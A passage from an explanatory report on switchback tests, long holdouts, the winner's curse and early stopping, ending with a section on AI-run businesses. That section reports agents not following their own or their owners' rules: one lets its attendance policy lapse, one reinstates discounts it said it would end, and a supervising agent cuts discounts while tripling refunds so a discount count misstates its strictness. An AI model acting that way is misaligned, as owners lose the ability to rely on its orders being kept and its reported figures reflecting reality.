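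In their simulations, the test detected strong anticipation more often than weak anticipation. Running the experiment for longer adds little, because most redrawn schedules differ from the real one within the first few redrawn blocks. With fair coins, half first differ at the first redrawn block, a quarter at the second, and so on. A one-sided p-value can fall below 0.05 only if the last outcome before each of the first five redrawn blocks fits the pattern expected from anticipation. When each outcome is a single ride, one unusual passenger can prevent a significant result. Averages over several minutes would be less noisy, but passing the test would still be weak evidence that nobody reacted to the schedule, so keeping the schedule secret remains the better protection.

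### Faults to look for

Some faults show up in simple comparisons that a reviewer can make before looking at the estimated effect. Kastelman and Ramesh write that checking each policy's share of deliveries is enough to catch most cases of bias at DoorDash. With fair coins, each policy should handle about half, but the reviewer has to allow for differences in block size. In a company with 100 regions, half-hour blocks and Pankratev's typical order volumes, the standard error of the share after one day is

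½ × √((1 + 1.5²)/4,800) = 1.3 percentage points.

A split of 51 to 49 after one day is therefore unremarkable. A formula that assumes deliveries are independent would put it six standard errors from an even split and raise a false alarm. After two weeks, the correct standard error is 0.35 points, and the same split is a real warning. A higher fee could also cause it, because the fee reduces orders by design. To test for a fault under such a policy, the reviewer needs a measure of traffic that the policy can't affect.

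A dispatch algorithm that selects easy jobs also produces unequal shares, because it leaves long deliveries for the other policy to complete. To check whether this is the cause, the reviewer can compare the average distance from restaurant to customer, which should be the same under both policies. If the new algorithm's deliveries are faster but also cover shorter distances, at least part of its advantage comes from the mix of jobs.

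The reviewer can find overlapping experiments by comparing their schedules. Suppose another team's test was running in 70% of the blocks with the new policy but only 40% of those with the old one. If that test adds five minutes to deliveries, it makes the new policy look 1.5 minutes slower than it is. Independent coin flips make such a large imbalance unlikely over hundreds of blocks, but it can easily happen with only ten.

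Statistical adjustments can introduce bias, and Sneider warns against adjusting for variables related to the treatment's effect. If a busy-time fee speeds up deliveries by bringing out more couriers, an analysis that adjusts for the number of couriers removes the effect the firm wants to measure. A reviewer should be suspicious of an effect that shrinks sharply after such an adjustment.

A carryover length chosen after seeing the data is hard to spot, because the final report may mention only one length. The reviewer should ask for an analysis plan dated before the test and for the results at other lengths. An analyst who tests five lengths at the 5% significance level and reports the best result would find a false effect 23% of the time if the results were independent. The results rely on much of the same data, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

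Liu and Zhong warn against using the same outcomes to choose the carryover length and to test the total effect. In their simulations, doing so barely changed the false positive rate, which was 4.1% to 5.9%, compared with 4.0% to 6.0% when the length was fixed in advance. But the selection procedure chose the shortest length, 250 requests, about 95% of the time, so the two analyses were nearly always identical. A firm that needs data to choose the length can run a separate pilot, then wait for carryover to fade before starting the main test. Splitting one continuous run in two isn't enough, because the first half can still affect the second.

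## Using long holdouts to measure what short swaps miss

When Uber raises fares in a city, drivers earn more per hour at once, but most of the gain is gone about two months later. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023) traced this in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, using weekly data from 36 American cities between 2014 and 2017. In the first week after a 10% fare increase, hourly earnings rose by about 6%. By the eighth week, they were only about 1% above their old level.

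The higher pay led drivers to work more hours, while the higher fares led riders to travel less, so more drivers were competing for fewer trips. The share of working time that drivers spent carrying passengers hardly changed in the first week, then fell by 7% to 10%, depending on the method of calculation. Riders waited about 6% less because the nearest free car was closer.

Uber chose which fares to change, largely based on how busy its drivers were, rather than randomising the changes. Every city in the data had several changes, so there was no unchanged city to compare them with. The three researchers, two of whom worked for Uber, found no sign that the cities were already following different trends before a change. They also found that fare cuts had effects similar in size to those of fare increases, but in the opposite direction.

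An hourly switchback could not have found this pattern. Drivers decide how much to work based on their average pay over the week, so the extra drivers would be on the road at both fares, and their effect would cancel out of the comparison. Uber would see roughly the first week's gain. A burn-in wouldn't help, because this change builds up over many blocks. To see earnings fall back, Uber would have to keep some randomly chosen cities on the old fare for more than two months.

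### Algorithms that learn from the test

Software can also take weeks to adjust. In spring 2022, a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users ran a one-week campaign to discourage late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until each user had been shown one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

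Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later, long after the platform had stopped boosting the clips. Total use rose by about 2% in the first week and stayed up by about 1% for six more weeks. Even a short test would have shown that the campaign backfired immediately, but it would have missed how long the effect lasted.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender system had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. The clips prompted these users to watch, and the system learned from what they did. Treated users' feeds also changed in ways the campaign hadn't aimed for. In the eight weeks afterwards, the share of videos about games in their feeds was 3.9% larger than in the control group's, and the share about books was 2.4% smaller.

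The clips might instead have worked as advertisements for celebrity content, changing what users wanted. Luo and colleagues argue against this, but treated users also watched more of what the system offered them in almost every category, which would fit either a change in taste or better recommendations. The random assignment gives strong evidence that the effect lasted, but the evidence that the algorithm's learning caused it is weaker.

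In a switchback, this effect would be carryover lasting two months. Withdrawing a policy may not undo its effects if the system that carried it out has learned from it.

### How often short tests mislead

The August 2026 paper by Sigerson and colleagues gives the best account of how common such problems are. Its 25 authors drew up a list of propositions and revised them at a one-day workshop with experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run. In a study of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, 95% of launch decisions would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft could not find an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

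The participants named changes to content quality, heavy monetisation in games, and pricing as exceptions. In the table, two effects involving content quality and one involving notifications reversed sign, while two others kept their sign but changed a lot in size.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed several quality signals from its ranking for a random group | After one month, impressions up about 0.4% | After two years, lower overall activity |
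| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time down 0.5% | After three months, watch time above the holdout group's |
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher |
| Pinterest added badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |
| Pandora, a music service, varied its advertising load | Effects measured at two months | After a year, effects could be more than twice as large |

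In the Facebook holdout, the signals against clickbait and pages built mainly to carry advertisements mattered most. People click on such things, so showing them raises activity at first. Bing saw something similar when it deliberately made its search results worse. Users put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually came back less often, so a two-week count of searches might have made the change look like a success.

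*The Price is Right* (Le and Deng, 2023) attributes errors in Airbnb's pricing tests to another cause, the sale of goods that expire. Suppose a new rule sets a high price for a summer night when it goes on sale in January, then lowers the price as the date approaches. The rule loses bookings in the first few weeks and looks bad. Many of those nights sell later, after a short test has ended. Airbnb's tests of pricing algorithms typically last four months.

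The view that reversals are rare is the informed opinion of people who run these tests, but nobody has yet systematically measured how often reversals happen. The Netflix comparison stops at two months, so it could have missed a reversal like Facebook's, which appeared somewhere between one month and two years. Participants suspected that published cases exaggerate the problem because reversals make interesting reading. But they also said that teams end most tests early when the effects are very large and keep long tests mainly for important launches, so the companies' own records aren't a fair sample either.

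Short and long tests may also need to agree on the size of an effect, not only its sign. If Pinterest's badges had annoyed users so much that only a gain of at least 5% justified them, the early 7% gain would have led to the wrong decision.

Participants still thought that the short-run effect on a metric was often the best available forecast of its long-run effect, and that elaborate models could hardly improve on it. A firm can check such forecasts only by running some tests for a long time, and it has to keep checking because teams change their behavior once they have a target. One participant described a firm that finds that use on day 7 predicts use on day 60. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, use on day 7 rises but becomes a poor predictor of use on day 60.

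### Holding back one feature or everything

A single-feature holdout keeps one change from a group of users while everyone still gets all other updates to the product. Any difference between that group and the other users is then due to that change. At least seven of the platforms in the workshop ran some of these tests for three months or more, and Facebook and Pinterest ran theirs for over a year.

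A firm can't run a long holdout for every launch. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, and each long holdout means maintaining an extra version of the product. Most holdouts are therefore cumulative, with one group kept off all the launches in a period, so the firm doesn't learn which launches caused the result.

In a cumulative holdout, the firm has to keep the holdout group out of tests as well as launches, or its members will see new features while teams are trying them out. Other users take part in tests, including tests of features that fail, so Statsig, which sells testing software, describes its holdout results as the combined effect of launched and active experiments. To measure only the changes it kept, a firm needs a third group that takes part in no tests but receives each successful feature at launch.

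### How many people, and for how long

Suppose a firm has N users and holds out a share f of them. With σ for the standard deviation of the outcome between users, and the same 5% significance level and 80% power as before, the smallest effect it can reliably detect is

2.8 × σ / √(N × f × (1 − f)).

Spotify gives the example of a 2% holdout among ten million monthly users, or 200,000 people. The table applies the formula to a firm with ten million monthly users, for an outcome such as spending, with an assumed standard deviation of three times the average.

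| Share held out | People held out | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 2.7% |
| 2% | 200,000 | 1.9% |
| 5% | 500,000 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

A quarter's launches may together move spending by 2%, but one feature seldom does, and smaller effects are hard to detect even in large tests. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) reports on repeats of eight common website tests. The repeats had a median of 2.4 million users each but still lacked the statistical power to measure revenue per user or purchase rates within a practical time.

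The held-out group is the smaller one, so its size largely determines the precision. The firm should still compare it with everyone else. Statsig compares the held-out users with a random sample of equal size, which in this example would raise the smallest detectable effect from 1.9% to 2.7%. The firm can also adjust for each person's behaviour before the holdout began. If earlier and later spending have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for earlier spending removes about half the variance. The adjustment will usually help less as the months pass, because the correlation weakens.

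If the firm holds out whole cities, its sample size is the number of cities rather than the number of users. Suppose the firm operates in 100 cities, and six-month growth in orders varies across them with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The smallest difference it can detect is about 5.1 points with five cities held out and about 2.8 points with 20 held out.

The length of a holdout depends on how slowly the effect grows. Workshop participants said that when a social media company changes its content ranking, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the remaining gap keeps halving every 30 days, a test would show 15% of the final effect after one week, 28% after two weeks, 75% after two months and 88% after three. Short tests also miss people who rarely open the app, since anyone who doesn't visit during the test isn't in the data.

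### Keeping the group clean

The firm should draw the group at random before the first launch and record who is in it. It also has to assign the same share of new customers to the group as they join, or the held-out group will end up with older accounts than the group it is compared with. The firm should include everyone it assigned in its analysis, even those who have left. If the old version drives away its least satisfied users, analysing only those who stay makes that version look better than it is.

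Once a group is held out, every team has to keep its changes from reaching it. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* warns that one team forgetting is enough to contaminate the comparison. Hundreds of Spotify's teams launch changes at the same time, so the company enforces the exclusion in the software that assigns users to features. If ten launches each add the same amount and one of them reaches the whole held-out group by mistake, the firm measures only 90% of the true gain.

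Other leaks are harder to stop. Held-out users may see different content because their friends have a new feature, and they use servers and databases that engineers have updated for everyone. A recommender trained on all users' behaviour will also apply what it learned from the new version to the old one. The firm could train a separate model only on the held-out group's data, but Sigerson and colleagues point out that the algorithm may then behave differently in the experiment from how it behaves after launch.

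Some features work only when people use them together. Kala and Wong (2026) describe Airbnb hosts who share a listing with a co-host. If a launch gives only one of them a new messaging tool, the two can become confused and work against each other, and one host's access to the tool affects what the other does. A well-publicised launch makes this worse. Assigning connected hosts to the same group would keep most of these pairs together.

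A holdout can also distort the firm's other tests. Some features, such as better video calls, work on a link between two users, and neither gets the feature on that link if one of them is held out. Suppose a share f of users is held out and a share p is in a new test of such a feature. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* puts the difference in exposure between the test's two groups at (1 − f) × (1 − p/2) of what it would be in a full launch. In a very small test, treated users get the feature on about 95% of their links if the firm holds out 5% of users, and on about 80% if it holds out 20%. With the 20% holdout, the test's result is about a fifth too small unless the firm corrects for this.

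### Why adding up the winners overstates the gain

A firm that adds up the results of its successful tests instead of running a long holdout usually overestimates its total gain. A feature can pass a test through luck as well as merit, and the total includes the luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose a firm runs 100 tests. The true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, and each test has a standard error of 0.5%. The firm launches every feature with a significant positive result (an estimate above 0.98%). About eight features pass, with an average measured gain of 1.3% and an average true gain of 0.65%. The firm therefore reports a total gain of 10.8%, when the true total is 5.4%.

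If the true effects have a standard deviation of τ, centred on zero, and each test has a standard error of s, then for effects that follow a bell curve

expected true effect = measured effect × τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here the factor is one half. With four times as many users in each test, s falls to 0.25% and the factor rises to 0.8. Running more tests of the same size doesn't help. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) points out that the bias remains even with infinitely many experiments, as long as each one is finite.

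Lee and Shen's *Winner's Curse* (2018), from Airbnb, examined how adding up only the significant results inflates a company's estimate of its total gain, as *MUSE* (2025) summarises it, and proposed estimators that remove the bias. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), from Amazon, shows that the usual estimates can also distort budgets when a company funds product groups by their measured impact, because a group that runs many noisy tests would look more productive than one that runs a few precise ones. The paper proposes a Bayesian estimate, which, like the formula above, depends on correct assumptions about how large true effects tend to be.

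A firm can avoid those assumptions if it picks the winning features using a random half of the users in each test and measures their effects using the other half. The luck that helped a feature pass in the first half doesn't affect its result in the second. This leaves only half the data for each step, and it corrects only for selection. If an effect fades after launch, or two features do the same job, the corrected total is still wrong.

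A holdout measures the combined result directly. In the example above, a firm with ten million users and a 2% holdout would estimate the result at around 5.4%, give or take 1.3 points, which is precise enough to rule out 10.8%. This assumes the outcome is as variable as the spending in the earlier table.

The winner's curse isn't enough to explain the gap, though. Spotify stresses interactions between changes, such as a new layout that undoes part of an earlier improvement. Eppo, another vendor of testing software, cites evidence from Microsoft that unexpected interactions are rare and tiny, and says they rarely cause a large gap. Fading effects and a contaminated holdout would also produce the same gap. A firm can at least calculate the winner's curse from its test results, so it should correct for that first and look for other causes only if a gap remains.

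Split's *Experiment results put together are a lot more than my actual growth* suggests dividing the holdout's result by the summed result and using the ratio to measure how much such sums should shrink. The ratio here is 0.5, but uncertainty in the holdout alone gives a range of about 0.38 to 0.62. Applying the ratio to the next quarter's total also assumes that the next quarter's tests will be about as large and their features about as good.

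### Releasing the group

Firms release holdout groups partly to limit how long anyone goes without improvements. But if they release a group as soon as the quarter ends, as in the version that Garg teaches, they have little time to measure the effects of the latest launches. Suppose a firm launches features evenly over 90 days, and each feature's effect moves half of the remaining way to its full size every 30 days. On the last day, the difference between the held-out group and everyone else is only 58% of the eventual gain. Keeping the group for another 90 days raises this to 95%. During those extra days, the firm has to give both groups the same new launches, which may be impossible if a new feature builds on one that the held-out group never received.

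Holding the group for longer creates another problem, because the old version ages. After a year, its users may have an app that no longer works well with new phones or with what other users send them, and part of the measured gain then reflects the harm of neglecting the old version. The newer version has also changed many times, which Sigerson and colleagues list among the unsolved problems of long experiments. The firm measures the effect of a sequence of changes, and no established method separates the final version's long-run effect from that of the versions before it.

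Measurements taken after the holdout group is released are also useful. Both groups then have the same service, so any remaining difference comes from the past, through habits people formed, customers who left, or what an algorithm learned about them. The sleep campaign's eight follow-up weeks provided this kind of measurement. A firm that releases only half the holdout group at first can also see how quickly the released users catch up by comparing them with those still waiting.

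## Limiting the cost and disruption of a temporary policy

A temporary policy has four drawbacks for a firm. The firm may run a worse policy for part of the time, and each changeover causes disruption. Customers and workers may find the changes confusing or unfair, and engineers have to keep two policies working at once. The firm can estimate the first two drawbacks before it starts.

### A budget for eight cities

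Suppose a firm tests a policy in eight cities for 28 days and flips a fair coin for each city every two days to decide whether that city uses the new policy. It expects to lose $500 for each day a city spends on the new policy. Each change of policy in a city costs another $200 in staff time and mishandled orders.

The test covers 224 city-days. On average, half of them have the new policy, which costs 112 × $500, or $56,000. Each city has 14 blocks and therefore 13 points at which its policy could change. It changes at half of them on average, so the eight cities make 52 changeovers, which cost $10,400. The total is $66,400. For C cities, D days, blocks of l days, a daily loss of L and a changeover cost of S,

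expected cost = C × D × L/2 + C × (D/l − 1) × S/2.

The coin flips could easily raise or lower the bill by $10,000. The formula also leaves out the changeovers at the start and end of the test. If every city has the old policy before and after the test, these add eight changeovers on average, or $1,600.

Four-day blocks reduce the changeovers to 24 and the cost to $60,800, but they halve the number of blocks to compare. The figures in the last column of the table are for a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring days, as in one of the earlier examples, and no carryover.

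| Block length | Blocks | Expected changeovers | Expected cost | Standard error compared with two-day blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 224 | 108 | $77,600 | 18% lower |
| 2 days | 112 | 52 | $66,400 | – |
| 4 days | 56 | 24 | $60,800 | 17% higher |
| 7 days | 32 | 12 | $58,400 | 27% higher |

Longer blocks cost less in the table only because every row assumes a 28-day test. To match the precision of 28 days of two-day blocks, the firm would have to run four-day blocks for 40 days, at a cost of $87,200. If the firm drops the first day of every block to limit carryover, the standard error with four-day blocks is 11% higher than with two-day blocks, instead of 17% higher.

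A firm can save more by using the new policy less often. If each block has a one-in-five chance of getting the new policy, the test needs 44 days to reach the same precision but costs only about $46,000. This suits a firm that can wait and fears that the new policy will do badly. The $500 figure has to be a pessimistic guess, because a firm that knew the policy lost money wouldn't test it.

### Who bears the cost

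The design also determines who loses money. Suppose a new rule cuts couriers' pay by $10 per two-hour block, and a courier works 40 blocks a month. If the firm randomises by courier and assigns her to the new rule, she loses $400 while a colleague in the control group loses nothing. In a switchback that randomises by block, she loses $200 on average, and about 95% of couriers with the same hours lose between $140 and $260. The switchback spreads the loss more evenly, but makes everyone's pay less predictable.

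The firm could repay the couriers after the test. But if it promises this in advance, they have little reason to change their behavior, so the firm doesn't learn how they would react to a lower rate without repayment.

Holdouts put the burden on the same people for months, which is one reason to draw a new group each cycle. Statsig's *Don't be a Holdout holdout* (2022) adds that customer-support staff need a quick way to see who is in the group, so they can explain to a caller why her app lacks a publicly available feature.

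Holdouts make extra work for engineers because every feature that a firm holds back splits the code into two paths, one for people who have the feature and one for people who don't. Engineers have to test both paths and can't remove the old one until the holdout ends. If the old path breaks and nobody notices, the firm compares the new feature with a broken version of the product. Statsig recommends checking the held-out group about once a month to catch this.

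A holdout can also become more expensive as the feature succeeds. According to Statsig, Instagram held out a large group of users when it first introduced advertising, because it showed few advertisements and needed to detect small effects. As the advertising business grew, Instagram gave up more revenue on those users. Shrinking the group took months and could have ruined the company's main holdout for measuring the effect of advertisements. If an effect grows tenfold, a firm can detect it with about a hundredth as many held-out people, so it should plan from the start how to release some of them.

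### Expiry, pilots and limits on harm

A temporary policy should end automatically. But according to *Switchback V2*, Statsig's guide to its switchback tool, a test keeps switching after its target duration unless the firm turns on a setting that stops it and returns everyone to the default written in the code. In the eight-city example, running the test two weeks too long would add $33,600, half the original budget.

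The firm should check that the default is the policy it wants to restore, since someone may have edited the code during the test. It also needs a rule for transactions that begin before the temporary policy expires and finish afterward. For example, a customer who accepted a delivery fee at 5:58 should pay that fee even if the policy ends at 6:00.

A small first stage limits the damage from mistakes. David McKenzie's *Learning from how Tech Companies do Experiments* (World Bank) describes how Uber first studies historical data, talks to customers and runs simulations, then pilots a new product in one or two cities to make sure it works before running experiments. Suppose a software fault raises the loss in the eight-city example from $500 to $5,000 per city-day, and the firm takes four days to find it. A pilot in one city would lose $20,000 in that time, while the full test would lose $80,000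 on average. Four days in one city is far too little to measure an ordinary effect, so the firm should use the pilot only to look for faults.

A firm can enforce some limits on harm without statistics. For example, it can stop a test once it has paid $20,000 in refunds, because it can count the refunds. But a limit such as "stop if the policy slows deliveries by three minutes" relies on an estimate, and a few slow blocks can trigger it by chance.

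Unusual results also don't always mean harm. *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter on online experiments, describes a Bing test that lengthened the title line of advertisements. Within hours, the test set off an automatic alert for revenue that was too high. The change turned out to be the best revenue-generating idea in Bing's history. A firm might therefore let an alert pause a test while someone investigates, and reserve automatic cancellation for serious harm.

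The firm should also decide in advance which dates to leave out, because if it chooses after seeing the results, it can drop the days that count against the policy it prefers. A busy-time fee may cost far more on New Year's Eve than on an ordinary evening, and one such evening can dominate the results of a short test. If the second week of the schedule reverses the first, the firm has to drop the matching day in the other week as well to keep the weekdays balanced. Leaving out holidays means the firm learns nothing about how the policy works on them.

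### Checking the results before the end

A firm that checks its results every week and stops at the first significant one will too often find effects that aren't real, because each check adds another chance of a false positive. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Monte Carlo Simulations in A/B Testing* (2024) shows this by simulating tests of policies that have no effect. At the usual threshold, four equally spaced checks raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 13%, and 20 checks raise it to about 25%.

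Group sequential methods raise the threshold so that all the checks together produce a false positive only 5% of the time. The table gives the thresholds for four weekly checks, in standard errors, under the two best-known rules.

| Rule | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual threshold every week | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 13% |
| Pocock | 2.36 | 2.36 | 2.36 | 2.36 | 5% |
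| O'Brien–Fleming | 4.05 | 2.86 | 2.34 | 2.02 | 5% |

Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop early, but the firm has to plan for a test about 20% longer to keep the same power. The O'Brien–Fleming rule adds only about 2% to the length, because it stops the test in the first week only if the effect is very large. A rule for stopping a harmful policy can use a lower threshold than either, since a false alarm only ends the test of a harmless policy.

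These thresholds assume enough blocks for the averages to follow a bell curve. The owners of a single AI-run firm would probably have too few. With a two-sided randomisation test based on fair coin flips, they would need at least 16 blocks before any result could pass the first O'Brien–Fleming threshold.

Group sequential rules work best when the firm fixes the number of checks beforehand. A firm that wants to check at any time can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with 95% probability, however often the firm checks. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) develops a version for experiments that run over time and applies it to three experiments at Netflix. Confidence sequences are less precise than ordinary confidence intervals. In a common type, the intervals are at least one and a half times as wide.

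If the effect varies from week to week, even a valid early result describes only the weeks so far. A policy that does well in a sunny first week may do badly in a rainy one. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) argues that, when conditions change over time, the purpose of anytime-valid methods is to report honestly what the firm knows so far, not to stop early and declare a winner.

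Stopping early also exaggerates the effect, even when the firm uses a correct threshold. Suppose a policy truly raises sales by 1%, and a four-week test has an 80% chance of detecting this. After one week, the standard error is 0.71%, so under Pocock's rule the firm stops the test for a gain only if the estimate is above 1.7%. Any estimate high enough to stop the test then overstates the true gain by at least two thirds. Stopping early for harm exaggerates the harm in the same way.

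This is another case of the winner's curse. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) explains that the bias typically grows with the noise and the threshold, and both are high when a test stops early. *Let Them Peek* (2026) recommends either using an estimator that accounts for the stopping rule or shrinking the estimate towards zero. If the firm's past effects had a standard deviation of 1% around zero, the shrinkage formula given earlier would reduce an estimate of 1.7% to 1.1%.

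*Let Them Peek* also warns that people often hesitate to stop when a result crosses the threshold, because they want more data to confirm it. This delay wastes the time that stopping early was meant to save, though it doesn't create extra false positives. The paper therefore recommends that software carry out the stopping rule. When the rule is a limit on harm, hesitating also prolongs the harm.

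### Uber's waiting-time test

Uber's Express POOL offered a lower price to riders who would share a car, walk a short distance and wait a little longer. It is the subject of a Harvard Business School case by Farronato, MacCormack and Mehta, first published in 2018. *Experimental Design For Causal Inference Through An Optimization Lens* (Zhao, 2024) draws on the case to describe how Uber runs a switchback in a city such as Boston. Each block lasts about 160 minutes, which gives nine blocks a day, and a typical test runs for two to four weeks, or 126 to 252 blocks.

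*Uber's Express POOL Launch Strategy*, a student's answer to the case, posted on Scribd, describes the Boston test as a comparison of two-minute and five-minute waits. A longer wait gives the software more time to match riders going the same way, which should lower the cost per ride. The student expected more riders to cancel, especially in cold weather, but reports no results. If a fair coin chose the wait, about half of all requests would get the longer one, adding up to 25 hours of total waiting for every 1,000 requests.

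A paper for EPIC, a conference on ethnography in business, reports that in the first month after Express POOL launched, its riders waited 40 seconds longer on average than riders using the original POOL. The share of requests that Uber matched with another rider was 3.6% higher, and riders took 4.6% more shared trips. These figures don't measure the effect of a five-minute wait. They also compare people who chose different products, and those who chose Express POOL may have been travelling at times or on routes that were easier to match.

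Express POOL riders had at least agreed to wait in return for a lower price. They hadn't agreed to a test that might lengthen the wait, but the firm was changing a condition they already knew about.

### Instacart's price tests

Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company, let retailers show different shoppers different prices for the same item in the same shop at the same time. It bought the pricing-software company Eversight for $59 million in 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Instacart shuts down dynamic AI pricing experiments following scrutiny of its tests* (2025). Quartz reports that Instacart began offering these tests in 2023 and limited them to ten retailers.

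In December 2025, Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups published an investigation in which 437 shoppers in four cities filled Instacart baskets at the same time. Nearly three in four items had more than one price, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) estimated that the price differences could cost a family up to $1,200 a year. A family would lose that much only if it kept getting the higher prices. If Instacart set each item's price at random on every visit, most of a family's gains and losses would cancel out over a year.

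The critics objected to more than the amount. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the practice "creepy, costly, and unfair" in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Statement After Instacart Ended All Item Price Tests* and complained that companies were doing it quietly. Seven other senators, quoted in Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, feared that shoppers would find it harder to compare prices and that companies would have more reason to collect personal data.

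Instacart defended such tests by saying that they help retailers decide where to lower prices for everyone. In the example quoted in FOX 26 Houston's *Instacart ending price test program after backlash*, a price cut might greatly increase sales of cereal but have less effect on sales of frozen vegetables. Instacart also said that it had never based the tests on personal data, demographics or individual shopping behaviour. This addresses the charge of surveillance, but not the complaint that shoppers didn't know about the tests.

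On December 22, Instacart ended all item price tests and promised that two families buying the same items from the same shop at the same time would see the same prices. Retailers can still charge different prices at different shops, and retailers and food brands can still test promotions, which Instacart described to Consumer Reports as standard industry practice. If only some shoppers get a $1 discount on a $5 item, they pay $4 while others pay $5, so the company removed only part of what its critics disliked.

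A switchback that changed all of a shop's prices at once would be consistent with the promise of equal prices. But Instacart has ruled out item price tests of any kind, and shoppers might also object to random prices that change by the hour.

In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber, Lyft and DoorDash, to explain how they set prices. The inquiry also covers how delivery and ride-hailing companies calculate workers' pay (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). It is a market study and doesn't accuse any of the nine companies of breaking the law. Still, a firm that budgets only for lost sales and changeovers leaves out the cost of answering such inquiries.

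Secrecy helps a firm's experiment but can make a later scandal worse. After the public backlash against Facebook's test of whether happy and sad posts affected users' moods, many companies concluded that they should keep their experiments quiet, according to McKenzie's summary of a book by Michael Luca and Max Bazerman. Luca and Bazerman argue for publishing more experiments, because customers who know that a firm is always testing improvements are less likely to feel deceived. A firm can be open without spoiling a switchback if it keeps the schedule secret. It can say that it runs price tests, state the largest price difference any customer will face, and publish the results afterwards.

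### Policies that are expensive to swap

In the eight-city budget, if each changeover costs more than about $1,000, the changeovers together cost more than the worse policy. Many business decisions cost far more than that to reverse. At $20,000 each, the 52 changeovers would cost more than a million dollars.

A firm that dismisses its night staff on Monday can't expect the same people to return on Wednesday with the same goodwill. It could instead test a smaller night staff by moving some of them to other shifts for two weeks, so that nobody loses their job. Supplier contracts pose a similar problem, though a firm can sometimes sign a short trial contract.

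Switching off a safety rule can cost little, but a single accident may cost more than the whole test could save. Accidents are also rare, so a short test would probably show no difference even if the rule prevented many of them over a year. A firm can more safely test a stricter rule against the current one, because nobody loses protection.

A firm also can't easily undo what customers remember. StubHub, a ticket marketplace, tested hiding its fees until the final checkout page. McKenzie reports that customers who saw the fees late were more likely to buy and chose more expensive tickets. StubHub followed them for a year and found them less likely to return in the first few months, although the extra revenue outweighed this loss. It couldn't measure the damage to its reputation from abandoning a promise of "No surprise fees". If StubHub had switched between the two versions each day, a customer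 surprised by a fee on Tuesday might still have distrusted the site on Wednesday.

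## Designing a temporary order that tests an AI-run firm

The owners of an AI-run firm could test whether it follows a new order by switching the order on and off, as DoorDash does with a fee to measure the fee's effect on delivery times. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so anyone designing one has to draw on commercial experiments, the few small businesses that AI agents already run, and laboratory studies that change an agent's goal partway through a task.

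### AI-run businesses so far

The best-known real examples belong to Andon Labs, a start-up that studies AI safety by putting agents in charge of small businesses. An agent called Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices at Andon Market, the start-up's San Francisco shop, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. By August 2026, the shop had made sales but no profit.

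Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm through an agent called Mona. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays an account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson describes such businesses as having no human "decision-makers", though people still do the physical work. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay.

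A rule has already lapsed in a firm of this kind. Luna wrote an attendance policy, then lost track of it for months while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and reconsider. Stan writes that Luna recommended dismissing the worker only after that, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, saw something similar in 2025, when it let an agent called Claudius run a small shop in its office. After an employee questioned its discounts, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, then offered them again within days. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, in which another agent acted as Claudius's chief executive, partly to curb the discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive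 tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the whole price of an item. Counting only discounts would have made the shop seem much stricter than it was.

Unlike a single shop, a simulation can be run repeatedly. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2, and ran each model five times. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with $2,218 on average, but its worst result was $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. In its shortest run, it wrongly believed its stock had arrived, failed to fill the machine and declared the business closed.

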